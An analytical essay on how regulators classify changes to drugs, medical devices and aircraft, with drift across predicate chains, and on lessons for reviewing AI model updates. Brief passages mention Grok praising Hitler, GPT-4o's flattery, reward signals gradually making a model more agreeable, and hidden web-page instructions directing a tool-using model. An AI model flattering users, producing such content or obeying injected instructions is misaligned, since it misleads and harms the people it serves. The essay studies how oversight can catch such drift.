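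Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia. Their immune systems made antibodies that neutralised both the injected hormone and the hormone their own bodies produced. Their marrow almost stopped making red cells, and many came to depend on transfusions. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004, Charles Bennett and colleagues counted 175 reported cases among Eprex users since the start of 1998. They estimated 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years for the new formula in 2001–2003, compared with 6 for the version with albumin.

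Researchers still disagree about the cause. Johnson & Johnson's scientists argued that polysorbate 80 had drawn chemicals out of the uncoated rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and that those chemicals had strengthened the immune response. They pointed out that cases were much rarer with coated stoppers. Critics, including Huub Schellekens of Utrecht University, doubted that the chemicals could have this effect. Others suspected that the new formula let the hormone molecules cluster, especially in syringes stored at the wrong temperature. Most of the patients had also injected the drug under the skin, which tends to provoke more antibodies than injecting it into a vein.

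Cases fell by more than 80% after doctors changed how they gave the drug and people along the supply chain handled it more carefully. The company switched to coated stoppers at around the same time, so the fall in cases cannot show which explanation was right.

Sorting by type would have put this change in a high tier. Under the US rules for biological products, the eCFR's *Changes to an approved application*, a change of inactive ingredients is normally a major change. European regulators had even asked for this one. But the harm was too rare for testing to catch reliably. At 18 cases per 100,000 patient-years, a trial would need about 16,600 patient-years for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, far more than a company could reasonably run for a reformulation. If the company's explanation is right, the harm came from contact between the formula and the stopper, so a reviewer studying the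 formula alone could easily have missed it. A high tier gets a change more attention, but someone still has to monitor the product in use to catch rare harms.

### Myozyme: the same enzyme at a larger scale

The Eprex reformulation clearly changed the drug's recipe, but Genzyme ran into trouble by making more of the same drug. Its alglucosidase alfa replaces an enzyme that people with Pompe disease lack. The disease weakens muscles, and the infantile form, if untreated, usually kills within the first year or two. The FDA approved the drug as Myozyme in 2006. Genzyme produced it with living cells in 160-litre tanks, which could not meet demand, so it moved to 2,000-litre tanks.

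The enzyme's protein sequence was the same, but the attached sugar chains, which help it enter muscle cells, had changed. In 2008 the FDA decided that the drug from the larger tanks was a different product and needed its own licence application. European regulators let Genzyme sell it as Myozyme. American adults with the disease had to rely on a temporary access programme while Genzyme kept most of the 160-litre supply for children.

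In 2010 the FDA approved the larger-scale version, by then made in 4,000-litre tanks, under the name Lumizyme. It restricted the drug to patients aged eight and over with the late-onset form of the disease. In 2014 the agency reviewed new information, concluded that Lumizyme and Myozyme were chemically and biochemically comparable, and approved Lumizyme for patients of all ages.

The first increase in tank size was 12.5-fold. A company making an ordinary tablet could normally put an increase like that in its annual report, but for an enzyme grown in living cells, it led to a new licence and years of delay. The type of change, in this case a larger scale, is little guide to risk unless one also knows how sensitive the process is.

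In 2008, the FDA knew of a measured difference in a part of the molecule that affects how well the drug works, and it did not have the later evidence. Laboratory tests found the difference easily but could not show how much it mattered to patients, and American and European regulators disagreed about that. In light of the 2014 decision, the FDA may have been too strict in 2008, and the delay did harm patients.

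### Five AI changes, sorted as an illustration

No regulator sorts AI updates into these tiers, so the following is only an illustration. For a model, the nearest equivalents of "identity, strength, quality, purity and potency" are probably what it refuses to do, what dangerous tasks it can perform, and how honest and reliable its answers are.

| Change | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt edit | Minor, if it corrects a date or a product name | Major, if it affects tone, values or refusals |
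| New reward signal | None without a good record of similar signals | Major |
| Safety-classifier update | Moderate with immediate release, if it only lowers the score at which the classifier blocks | Major, if the developer retrains the classifier or makes it block less |
| Longer reasoning budget | Minor, within the range already tested | Major, beyond that range |
| New tool access | Minor, for something like a calculator | Major, if the tool lets the model act on the outside world |

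The name of a change, such as "system prompt edit", is a bad trigger for a fresh review. A developer might edit a prompt every day without affecting anything important, yet xAI blamed a few restored lines for Grok's praise of Hitler. Whoever sorts changes by risk therefore has to read what each edit changes.

A new reward signal resembles a new cell line for a biological drug, which the eCFR lists as a major change. Both alter the process that produces the whole product, so the effects can appear anywhere in it. A reward signal meant only to make answers to medical questions more helpful could also change how the model handles requests for malware.

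Lowering the score at which a safety classifier blocks a request is closer to adding a quality test, which a drug company can do as soon as the FDA receives its supplement. It still carries some risk, since a stricter classifier might block someone asking what to do about an overdose. Retraining is a more serious change because a retrained classifier can catch more attacks on average and still miss some that the old one stopped.

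The reasoning budget is the amount of text a model may write to work through a problem before it answers. Raising it does not change the model's weights but can make the model more capable, including at tasks such as hacking. The FDA's SUPAC-IR guidance is a useful precedent. A drug company can change mixing times within the range it has validated and report the change annually, but going outside that range requires a supplement and more tests. Similarly, a developer could run its dangerous-capability tests at the highest reasoning budget it expects to offer, then use any lower budget without retesting.

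Giving a model access to tools is more like changing a device's intended use. When a model can only draft emails, a person decides whether to send them. Once it can send them itself, a mistake or a malicious instruction hidden in a web page can do damage before anyone notices, even though the model is no more capable than before.

Drug and device rules offer conflicting precedents for urgent fixes, such as the prompt edit that OpenAI made overnight to reduce GPT-4o's flattery. Under the device guidance, a change intended to significantly improve safety would probably need clearance first. Under the drug rules, a manufacturer can add a stronger warning before the FDA reviews it. The drug approach seems better suited to AI, as long as the developer files a record the same day and someone outside the company reads it. Restoring the previous approved version should be easier still, as it is for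 device software.

The rule on linked changes would burden AI developers more. An OpenAI update that combines many adjustments would count as major if any one of them were major. Nearly every large post-training refresh would then need prior approval, and sorting changes by risk would save time only on the smaller changes in between.

Developers could reduce that burden by showing which kinds of changes rarely cause problems. The FDA was able to let tablet makers change their filler by 5% because it had research and thousands of earlier supplemental applications to draw from. AI developers have tested their models before and after many updates, so they probably have much of the equivalent evidence, but they publish little of it.

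## How small changes add up in medical-device predicate chains

A company can classify every change correctly, show each time that the new version is close to the previous one, and still end up with a product very unlike the one originally tested. The FDA prevents this for tablets by measuring changes from the approved formula. Its 510(k) system for medical devices has no such fixed baseline, because each cleared device can serve as the predicate for the next.

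### How a cleared device becomes the next predicate

The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023), a draft guidance, explains the legal test for substantial equivalence. In order, it works like this:

1. The company names a predicate. This can be a device that was legally on the market before May 28, 1976, one that the FDA has since moved out of the highest risk class, or one that the FDA has already cleared through a 510(k).
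2. The FDA checks that both devices have the same intended use. If they don't, the new device fails.
3. The FDA compares their technology. Only a significant change in materials, design, energy source or another feature counts as a difference.
4. If there is such a difference, the FDA asks whether it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the new device fails.
5. If it doesn't, the FDA checks that the company's test methods are suitable and that the data show the new device to be as safe and effective as the predicate.

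A company whose device fails 510(k) review can apply for premarket approval, the route for most high-risk devices. Premarket approval requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness, generally from clinical trials. The 510(k) route rarely requires such evidence. Hines, Lurie and colleagues reported in *Left to Their Own Devices* (2010) that only 10–15% of 510(k) filings contained any clinical data, and that 14% of cleared filings involved technology that differed from the predicate's.

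Nobody has to compare the new device with its predicate's predicate. If device B is close enough to its predicate, A, and device C is close enough to B, C may still be too different from A.

A recall does not necessarily end a predicate chain. The law bars companies from citing a device as a predicate if the FDA itself has taken it off the market or a court has found it adulterated or misbranded. But manufacturers carry out most recalls voluntarily, so other companies can usually keep citing the recalled device.

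### From a drug screen to a tumour test

Hines and colleagues traced one short chain, which ends in a cancer test:

| Cleared | Device | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Remedi HS Drug Profiling System | Tests for illicit drugs |
| 2005 | BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software | Compares a patient's blood results with a database to help diagnose autoimmune disorders |
| 2008 | Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test | Compares a tumour's RNA with that of 15 common tumours to suggest where a cancer began |

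The BioPlex software cited the drug-screening system as its predicate, and the Pathwork test cited the BioPlex software. All three use a computer program to compare a sample with a database. Almost everything else changed, including the kind of sample, the condition and the consequences of a wrong result. A mistaken result from the Pathwork test could lead doctors to treat a patient for the wrong cancer.

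The paper calls this "predicate creep". The case, chosen as an illustration, shows that very different products can count as equivalent if the company describes their function in general enough terms. It does not show that the tumour test worked badly, since the FDA can ask for data on a new test before clearing it.

A general description of a device can even displace better evidence about it. ReGen made an implant to replace part of a damaged meniscus, a pad of cartilage in the knee. In a two-year randomised trial, patients who received the implant did no better on any of the three main clinical measures than patients who had surgery without it. ReGen then applied for 510(k) clearance on the grounds that its implant was a surgical mesh, like those used to repair hernias. An FDA reviewer pointed out that none of the predicate meshes went into a weight-bearing joint. ReGen argued that bench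 tests, such as tensile strength, should count for more than the patients' results. The FDA rejected two applications but cleared a third in December 2008. In a preliminary report the following year, the agency criticised its own handling of the case, including how it had given in to pressure from the company and its supporters in Congress.

Predicate chains can also merge when one device is compared with several predicates. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh et al., 2013) traces the ancestors of DePuy's ASR XL hip implant across five decades, and *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) summarises the findings. The implant combined three design characteristics, which the company compared with different predicates. Because each characteristic had a record in an earlier device, the combination went on sale without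 a clinical trial of its own. The implant turned out to shed particles and DePuy recalled it, which shows that characteristics that are safe separately may not be safe together.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg found similar merging in the ancestry of the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot. Its network contains 50 devices under 15 FDA product codes, including those for freezing instruments, electric cutting tools and surgical gauze. Tracking product codes is quicker than comparing designs one by one and shows where a chain moves to a new kind of device, but not whether that change was dangerous.

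### The family tree of surgical mesh

The most thorough ancestry study covers surgical mesh, which surgeons implant to support weak or damaged tissue. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, started with all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015. They traced each mesh's predicates, then those devices' own predicates, as far back as public records allowed.

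For 74 of the new meshes, the predicates were on record. A typical mesh cited one predicate directly but had 33 different ancestors over about seven generations. One had 165. For 52 of the 74 meshes (70%), the chain went back to a product sold before the 1976 law, when manufacturers did not have to prove that a mesh was safe or effective. The other chains could be traced only as far as devices with missing records.

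The paper's abstract says that 97% of devices descend from six pre-1976 meshes. That figure seems to cover the whole family tree, but other papers have repeated it as the share of new meshes. The results support 70% for new meshes, although the true share is probably 100%, since every chain of equivalence must have a first device.

Zargar and Carr then looked for evidence supporting the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Mersilene Mesh had the most, with 183. Public records contained no clinical data for any of the 11. For three, the manufacturers said they had done bench tests but published no details. The FDA may hold more data than it has made public, so this finding applies only to publicly available evidence.

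Three meshes in the tree were later recalled for design or material faults that caused serious and lasting injuries. They made up less than 1% of the predicates, but 12 of the 74 new meshes (16%) descended from at least one of them. Timing helps explain this, since the recalled meshes had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls and new meshes typically cited predicates only about four and a half years old. Manufacturers could therefore build the next generation before anyone had identified the fault in the last one. AI developers often replace a model within months, so a fault that takes a year to surface could spread through several versions first.

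The pattern extends beyond mesh. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* (Pai, 2021) used software to trace the ancestry of 2,721 devices cleared in 2020. Every device then on the market for giving patients nitric oxide descended from a single product, which had been recalled for a design flaw. Insulin pumps were a counterexample, because the descriptions of pumps with the most serious recalls had little in common with those of pumps still on sale.

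Pai measured resemblance by comparing the wording of public summaries, which is a weak method. Two companies can describe the same pump differently, and a dangerous change in a valve might not alter the summary. He also found that the average similarity between a device and its predicate had stayed about the same since 2003. Even if the measure is right, the differences at each step can still add up until a device is very different from the first one in its chain.

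### Long series of supplements

Premarket approval starts from better evidence, but approved devices can also change gradually as manufacturers modify them through supplements. In a 2014 *JAMA* paper, Benjamin Rome and colleagues studied pacemakers, implantable defibrillators and related heart devices. Between 1979 and 2012, the FDA approved 77 original applications for such devices and 5,829 supplements to them, with a median of 50 supplements per original. Many supplements covered only manufacturing, but a patient might still receive a device whose approval rested partly on trials of a much earlier design.

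Unlike the mesh family, a cardiac series begins with a device that somebody tested directly, so reviewers have a sound baseline if they choose to use it. The FDA also sees the supplements, but not most letters to file.

### Why harm is harder to show than drift

The Pathwork chain, the mesh tree and the robot's network are all evidence of drift, but none of them measures whether patients did worse because of it. Zargar and Carr counted new meshes that descended from recalled ones without testing whether those meshes had inherited the fault.

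With only 12 descendants, Zargar and Carr would have struggled to show whether descent from a recalled mesh raises the risk of recall. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices Cleared Through the FDA 510(k)*, matched 3,194 plastic-surgery devices cleared from 2008 to 2023 with the FDA's recall database. They found that 6.2% had been recalled, compared with 11.4% of the 45,182 other 510(k) devices. The rate for mesh and similar tissue grafts was 10.8%. At that rate, we would expect about one recall among the 12 descendants, and between two and three if descent from a recalled mesh doubled the risk.

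Kadakia and colleagues' 2023 study in *JAMA* comes closer to linking a device's predicates with harm. According to Dhawan and colleagues' summary, devices that cited recalled predicates had a higher risk of later recall themselves. Faults passing down the chain would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations.

The main alternative explanation is the type of device. A new infusion pump that cites a recalled pump also has a battery, software and moving parts that can fail, so both might be recalled simply because pumps are complicated. The two devices may also come from the same company, whose quality control may be poor or whose managers may be unusually willing to issue recalls. Popular devices generate more reports of problems, and older ones have had more time to accumulate them. A convincing test would compare similar devices from similar makers, some with recalled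 predicates and some without, and check whether the later recall had the same cause as the earlier one.

Recalls are also a crude measure of harm. In Dhawan and colleagues' data, one manufacturer recalled an antibacterial suture because a machine had made holes in its packaging, and another recalled two lasers because a label lacked a danger symbol. The ASR hip probably harmed far more people than many devices whose recalls were rated most severe, but its recall received only the middle of the FDA's three severity ratings. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent contraceptive implant, without a recall.

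Whether 510(k) devices are recalled more often than devices with premarket approval depends on how researchers count. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, found that 12.6% of 510(k) devices had a recall within nine years, compared with 32.0% of devices with premarket approval. *Recall Rates of Total Knee Arthroplasty Devices Are Dependent on the FDA Approval Process* reports a higher rate for 510(k) devices. The 20 companies responsible for most recalls had 1,461 recalls for 8,202 devices cleared through 510(k) (17.8%) and 121 for 7,789 devices with premarket approval (1.6%).

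The denominators probably explain most of this reversal. The knee-implant paper counts 19,139 devices with premarket approval over 21 years. But *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that the FDA reviewed only 217 original applications from 2003 to 2007, so most of the 19,139 must be supplements. If a pacemaker with 50 supplements counts as 51 devices, a recall of that pacemaker hardly affects the rate. Dubin and colleagues' group is much smaller, so they seem to have counted only original approvals, which is the fairer way to compare products.

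In that review, 80 of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009 (71%) involved 510(k) devices, a figure critics often cite. By itself, it is little evidence of risk, because it also depends on how many devices took the 510(k) route. In Dubin and colleagues' later sample, more than 99% did. If the proportion was similar in the earlier period, 510(k) devices made up a smaller share of serious recalls than of the market.

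### The case for the pathway, and the 2011 verdict against it

Supporters of the 510(k) route can point to its low rate of serious recalls. In Dubin and colleagues' study, the chance of a recall in the most serious class within nine years was 0.9% for 510(k) devices and 5.8% for devices with premarket approval. Much of that gap reflects differences between the products, since an implanted defibrillator can do more damage than a wound dressing, so it is poor evidence that comparison with a predicate is a better form of review. The low rate does suggest that the 510(k) route has not let large numbers of dangerous devices into hospitals.

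The 510(k) route is also faster. In fiscal 2006 the FDA took an average of 54 days to review a 510(k) and 283 days to review an application for premarket approval. The agency clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) route, and a full clinical trial for each would be expensive and delay many useful improvements. Trials can still miss rare faults. Lefkovich and Rothenberg worry about predicate creep but accept that laboratory testing usually works well for small changes.

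The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, reviewed the pathway in 2011, concluded that substantial equivalence could not guarantee safety, and called for a replacement. The reasoning is hard to fault. A comparison can show that a new mesh is about as safe as an old one, but patients learn very little from that if nobody has established how safe the old one was.

The FDA kept the pathway, which seems reasonable on the evidence above for simple devices, whose faults show up quickly and do limited damage. The decision is much harder to defend for permanent implants whose predicate chains go back to untested devices. After injuries from pelvic mesh rose, the FDA issued orders in 2014 that moved two groups of mesh for pelvic organ prolapse into the highest risk class, so manufacturers had to provide direct evidence instead of relying on a predicate.

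### What the FDA has done about predicate choice

In 2018 the FDA proposed steering companies towards newer predicates. It considered publishing the names of devices cleared by comparison with older ones, starting with predicates more than ten years old. Public comments persuaded it that age alone was a poor test. An older implant may have years of safety data, while a recent software device is more likely to have modern protection against hackers.

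The draft guidance of September 2023 recommends instead that companies choose a predicate that:

- the FDA cleared on the basis of well-established test methods;
- has performed safely and as expected in use;
- has no unresolved safety problems related to its design or use;
- has had no design-related recall.

Under the FDA's draft guidance, if every available predicate has a known problem, the company should explain how its new device addresses it. The FDA also wants the public summary of each clearance to explain the choice of predicate. The draft does not change the legal test, and even a final version would not be binding, but BioWorld predicted that manufacturers might see it as little more than an attempt to limit which devices they could cite.

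The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed the document as "under construction", below two tiers of priorities. The agency published its fiscal 2027 plans on October 1, 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the top priorities include guidance on AI-enabled devices and surgical robots.

Companies can already ask the FDA for written advice on a predicate before they file. According to Holland & Knight's *FDA Releases Draft Commitments Letter For Medical Devices Review, Public Meeting Scheduled* (2026), a draft agreement with industry for fiscal 2028 to 2032 would also give them a new kind of follow-up request and keep review times largely the same.

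These measures should help companies avoid bad predicates, but they don't require anyone to measure the distance from the start of the chain. As an easy first step, Zargar and Carr suggested that the FDA publish each device's full ancestry so that companies and researchers can see at once whether it includes a recalled product.

### Five updates to a model

An AI model can drift in the same way if its developer compares each update only with the one before. Suppose a model scores 90 on a safety test when reviewers approve it, and the non-inferiority margin is 1 point. If five updates each lower the score by 0.8 points, every update passes, but the final model scores 86.

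| Version | Score | Loss against predecessor | Loss against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0 | – | – |
| Update 1 | 89.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Update 2 | 88.4 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Update 3 | 87.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Update 4 | 86.8 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Update 5 | 86.0 | 0.8 | 4.0 |

Each update passes when compared with its predecessor, but the fifth scores 4 points below the model that reviewers approved. The second update already fails when compared with that original model.

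In general, with a margin of *m* points and a baseline that moves with each release, *n* updates can lose up to *n × m* points without a single failure. With a fixed baseline, the total loss can never exceed *m*, however many updates there are. (This assumes that the test measures scores exactly. Real tests are noisy, so small losses are also hard to see.)

Updates won't always move a score in the same direction. If each one were equally likely to raise or lower it by 0.8 points, after five updates the score would typically differ from the original by 0.8 × √5, or about 1.8 points, in either direction. A steady loss needs a consistent cause, which post-training can provide if the developer uses similar reward signals each time. If users tend to prefer agreeable answers, for example, every update could make the model slightly less willing to contradict them. These small changes could accumulate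 over a series as long as OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o.

The developer should also keep a separate score for each risk. A model that gains 3 points in mathematics and loses 2 in refusing dangerous requests has a higher average score, but it may be less safe.

Drug trials have a similar problem, which statisticians call "biocreep". When an effective treatment already exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers test whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by no more than a small margin. Suppose 60% of patients recover without treatment and 80% recover with the first drug. If the margin is 10 points and each new drug is 8 points worse than the last, the recovery rates will be 72%, 64% and 56%. The third new drug is worse than no treatment, even though it was within the margin of its predecessor. Researchers usually guard against this by comparing new drugs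 with the treatment that has the best direct evidence, and by setting the margin well below that treatment's known benefit.

### When the original is a poor baseline

A fixed baseline prevents slow decline, but it also lets a developer undo improvements. If one update raises the safety score from 90 to 95 and the next lowers it to 89.5, the second update passes because it is only half a point below the original, even though the score has dropped 5.5 points. Comparing each update with both the original and its predecessor would catch this.

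A stricter rule would compare each update with the best version so far. But the best score in a long series is probably partly due to luck, so later versions could fail without being any worse. Retesting the best version would reduce this problem.

The original version is sometimes a bad baseline for judging later ones. Mersilene Mesh, the oldest ancestor of many later meshes, would be a bad baseline because nobody had to show that it was safe. An AI model released after a hurried review has the same weakness.

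Even if the original was sound, comparing against it can become less reliable as conditions change. An antibiotic that worked well in its first trials may work less well once bacteria develop resistance, so matching it becomes weaker evidence that a new drug works. Attackers may likewise discover new ways to get past a model's safeguards. If the original model and the update are equally vulnerable, the update passes the comparison even though neither is safe enough. Old test questions can also leak into training data and raise a new model's score without improving its behaviour.

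A change in use, such as access to new tools, also makes the original results less relevant. The developer could give the old model the same tools and test it again, but the old model might use them too poorly to do much harm. Its score would then be a misleading standard for a much more capable successor.

In all these cases, the developer needs a new baseline, which it should set by reviewing the current version directly against fixed requirements, such as a limit on how often the model helps with dangerous requests. A comparison with the previous version should not be enough, because if it were, every update would become the new baseline and the chain would start again.

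The developer should also keep the old snapshot working and run each new test on it. Reviewers could then see the cumulative change on the new test too, and ask whether users knowingly accepted that much change or never had a chance to notice it. The FAA also considers earlier design changes when it judges a new one.

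## Choosing which safety rules a changed aircraft must meet

Aviation standards tend to become stricter over time, so the maker of a changed aircraft has to know which year's standards apply. The aircraft might have to meet only the standards it was originally approved under (its certification basis), which can be decades old, or it might have to meet today's. The FAA decides this under its Changed Product Rule, mainly sections 21.19 and 21.101 of Title 14 of the US federal regulations.

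### Why the FAA wrote the rule

Before the early 1940s, anyone who changed an approved aircraft, even by fitting a different engine, had to apply for a new type certificate and meet the current standards. The FAA explained in 2000 that this caused little trouble because the standards hardly changed over short periods. Once the standards began to change quickly, the FAA's predecessor started requiring a new certificate only for quite extensive changes to an aircraft. For most other changes, the manufacturer could choose between the rules on its existing certificate and the current ones. The agency could require compliance with newer rules for a feature that had not been foreseen when the old ones were written, but not simply to make the aircraft safer.

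Manufacturers could therefore develop an essentially new aircraft in small steps without meeting all the newer standards. The 2000 rule made the latest standards the default, with exceptions. Previously the FAA had to show that the old rules were inadequate, but now most applicants have to show that they qualify for an exception. The rule became mandatory for large passenger aircraft in December 2001 and for other products a year later.

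The rule's wording was too broad. Applicants had to show that the "changed product" met the standards, and the regulations define a "product" as a whole aircraft, engine or propeller. Read literally, this meant proving again that the entire aircraft complied, at least with its original rules. In December 2012 the FAA replaced the phrase with "change and areas affected by the change". The agency called this a clarification because it had never demanded the wider proof in practice. Under the new wording, a great deal depends on identifying every affected area correctly.

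### From a proposed change to a set of rules

The FAA's *Establishing the Certification Basis of Changed Aeronautical Products* (2016) sets out the procedure. The manufacturer proposes how to classify its change, and the FAA makes the final decision.

The manufacturer first identifies its baseline and determines whether the change is minor or major. A minor change has no appreciable effect on the aircraft's airworthiness, and the manufacturer can normally keep using the old rules for it.

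When a manufacturer proposes a major change, it must also count earlier changes of the same kind. Suppose it wants to raise an aircraft's weight by 5%, after earlier increases of 4% and 3% that didn't change which rules the aircraft had to meet. The FAA treats this as an increase of about 12%, which is significant because it exceeds 10%. The count starts again once the affected part of the aircraft has moved to newer standards.

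Under section 21.19, a change is "substantial" if it is so extensive that the aircraft needs a substantially complete investigation of its compliance. This happens when most of the old evidence no longer applies and the manufacturer cannot argue from similarity to the earlier model. The aircraft then needs a new type certificate, and all of it must meet current rules.

If the change is not substantial, the manufacturer can choose to meet the latest rules for it and skip the remaining classification. Otherwise, the manufacturer groups changes that depend on each other. For example, it might lengthen the fuselage to carry more passengers, which adds weight and may require more thrust. The FAA judges these as one change. It would judge an unrelated cockpit upgrade separately, even if the manufacturer made it at the same time.

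Under section 21.101, a group of changes is automatically "significant" if any of these is true:

- The aircraft does not keep its general configuration.
- It does not keep its principles of construction, meaning the materials and building methods that determine its strength and behaviour.
- The assumptions behind its original certification no longer hold, for example because it will now land on water.

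A significant change and every area it affects must meet the latest rules, unless an exception applies. A change that is not significant can follow the aircraft's existing rules if they are adequate. For example, if a manufacturer adds a flight-critical electronic display to an aircraft whose existing rules do not cover lightning, the FAA will still require lightning protection.

The FAA's guidance includes lists of typical changes, which regulators in Europe, Canada and Brazil have also adopted. These examples are for large passenger aircraft:

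| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Moving from a high wing to a low wing | Substantial | Needs a substantially complete investigation |
| Lengthening the cabin | Significant | Alters the general configuration and assumptions about occupant safety |
| Replacing hydraulic brakes with electric ones | Significant | Alters assumptions about performance |
| Replacing steel brakes with carbon ones | Not significant | Meets none of the criteria |

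The criteria apply to the aircraft as a whole, so the same work can be classed differently depending on the project it is part of. Redesigning the floor is not significant by itself, but it becomes significant when the manufacturer does it to turn a passenger aircraft into a freighter. A change that is not significant may still need testing. For example, carbon brakes need certification, but under the old rules.

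### Affected areas and exceptions

A change can affect parts of the aircraft that nobody has modified. If a manufacturer adds a fuel tank, the existing tanks may stay unchanged, but the systems that transfer fuel and measure how much is left must now account for the new one. The whole fuel system may therefore count as affected. The manufacturer can keep the old rules for areas it considers unaffected, but it has to justify this to the FAA.

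Even in an affected area, the manufacturer can ask to use an older rule if complying with the latest one would not "contribute materially to the level of safety". It might cite a good service record or a design that already achieves most of the new rule's purpose. In one of the FAA's examples, a manufacturer adds winglets (upturned wing tips) and needs a few new fasteners in the wing's fuel tanks. The fasteners have sealed caps, which give more lightning protection than the old rule requires but less than the latest one does. If the manufacturer shows that full compliance would add little safety, the FAA can accept the caps, which then become a required part of the design.

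The manufacturer can also argue that compliance would be impractical, meaning that the cost is out of proportion to the safety gain. It can cite the cost of redesign and of demonstrating compliance, but not the cost of new drawings or its own lack of money. The FAA acknowledges that clear criteria for this exception are hard to specify.

The requirements are less strict for light aircraft. By default, changed aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds and changed helicopters without turbine engines of up to 3,000 pounds only have to meet the rules that already applied to them, but the FAA can require them to meet newer rules if the change is significant.

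Because the FAA can grant exceptions for particular rules and areas, a derivative may have to meet rules of many different dates. Some exceptions last through several models. In a hypothetical FAA example, the X-100 has two successors, the X-200 and X-300. The X-300's rule on damage tolerance (how well a structure survives cracks and other damage) still dates from the X-100 because the FAA granted an exception for the X-200. A manufacturer that proposes a related change to the X-300 must consider all the changes since the X-100 and assess whether the old rule is still good enough.

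### A fixed reference for "substantial" changes

After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, a derivative aircraft, Congress passed a law in 2020 that led to a review of the Changed Product Rule. An international working group of regulators made recommendations, and in 2024 the FAA set up a committee to develop them. Most of its members came from manufacturers and other aviation businesses, which have an interest in keeping derivatives affordable. The committee published its proposals in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024).

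The main disagreement was about which version to compare a changed aircraft with when deciding whether the change is substantial. The regulators want to use a "reference type design", which would be the original version or a later one that has gone through a complete investigation of compliance. They say section 21.19 always meant this, but in practice applicants have compared each new version with the one they were modifying. That allows the same drift as in chains of medical-device predicates.

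The committee was "generally not in favor" of a separate reference, but it drafted its recommendations assuming the idea would go ahead. It feared that the regulators' approach would discourage manufacturers from making changes that require a complete investigation, so it wanted manufacturers to be able to add further reference designs to the same certificate. For each new design, the manufacturer would have to show that the whole aircraft complied. Unlike the regulators, the committee would let a design meet some older rules if it achieved the safety aims of the latest ones.

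The committee's case is reasonable for new designs, because its approach would give manufacturers a reason to carry out complete investigations earlier. Its plan for existing aircraft is harder to defend. The committee expects many approved aircraft to be near or over the new limits, and it would let manufacturers designate some of them as reference designs. This would restart the count of changes for the aircraft that have changed the most. The committee's 2024 report does not specify what evidence a manufacturer would need to make this designation.

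The committee also proposed a more precise test. A change to a large passenger aircraft would be substantial if at least three of these applied:

- The manufacturer changes the main physical configuration or overall construction, for example by moving the engines from the tail to the wings.
- It makes a large change to the airframe, such as lengthening the fuselage by more than 40% or changing the wing area by more than 30%.
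- It changes critical systems so extensively that the aircraft's overall architecture, or the way the crew interacts with it, is different.
- It fits engines that work on a different principle.
- It changes thrust or maximum take-off weight by more than 45%.

The committee considered any single number misleading. Airbus increased the weight and thrust of its single-aisle aircraft by about 30% with few changes apart from a longer fuselage. Cessna increased the weight and thrust of its 560XL by up to 87% and made its fuselage and wingspan about 20% larger. The committee said neither aircraft needed a substantially complete investigation.

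However, three out of five is a high threshold. All the airframe changes count as one item, so an aircraft could have a much longer fuselage, a much larger wing and twice the weight and still meet only two, though changes that large would probably require other changes on the list. The committee would also exempt safety improvements, changes needed to meet environmental rules, aircraft for special uses such as firefighting, and applications filed within five years of the new rule. Its last exemption, for "other changes found to be acceptable to the FAA", could cover almost anything.

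### Redefining "significant"

In its 2024 report, the committee also tried to clarify when certification assumptions stop being valid. They would no longer be valid if the change created new hazards for the whole aircraft that required updated rules, or if the manufacturer could no longer reuse or extrapolate from its earlier way of showing compliance. Raising the maximum number of passengers would not invalidate the assumptions if the manufacturer could extrapolate from its old evacuation tests. The FAA's current list treats such an increase as significant, so this definition could let more changed aircraft stay under the old rules.

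In August 2025 the regulators raised a similar worry about the report's definition of a "product level change", a concept it used to decide which changes could be significant. They found the definition complex and imprecise, and thought it might reduce the number of changes classed as significant. It also seemed to cover only changes that affected both the operation and the design of an aircraft. The committee replied that it had not intended this, and adopted a simpler definition in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

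The 2026 addendum would define a significant change as a product-level change that alters the general configuration, principles of construction or certification assumptions but is not substantial. The manufacturer would still have to account for all relevant earlier changes. The committee would delete a phrase that makes significance depend partly on later changes to the regulations. This would make decisions more predictable and remove a contradiction, because the FAA also states that a change cannot become significant just because a later rule is important. But an aircraft with a modest change could then still be held to an old rule even where regulators have since found a serious hazard, unless the FAA judged the old rule inadequate.

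### A method for finding affected areas

For affected areas, the committee recommends a procedure that engineers repeat as the design develops:

1. List the key characteristics that the change affects, such as performance at low speed.
2. Work down from the whole aircraft to its systems, equipment and parts, noting every physical, functional or operational effect.
3. Match each affected area with the rules that apply to it.
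4. Return to the higher levels whenever a lower one reveals something new.
5. Take each affected function, list the ways it could fail, and check whether every system that could contribute is already on the list.

Winglets, for example, increase the load on the wing, which affects its internal structure even if that structure is strong enough to leave unchanged. They also change how the aircraft flies, so engineers have to adapt the autopilot. In the last step of the committee's example, the engineers consider the electrical supply and the airspeed sensors. They conclude that the winglets affect neither, but they have to record why.

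Some rules, including those on cockpit warnings and pilot workload, achieve their full purpose only when they apply to the whole aircraft. The committee recommends that manufacturers consider widening the affected area for such rules, but weigh the effort against the likely safety benefit. Manufacturers could therefore argue that the effort outweighs the benefit, much as they already do when they ask for exceptions.

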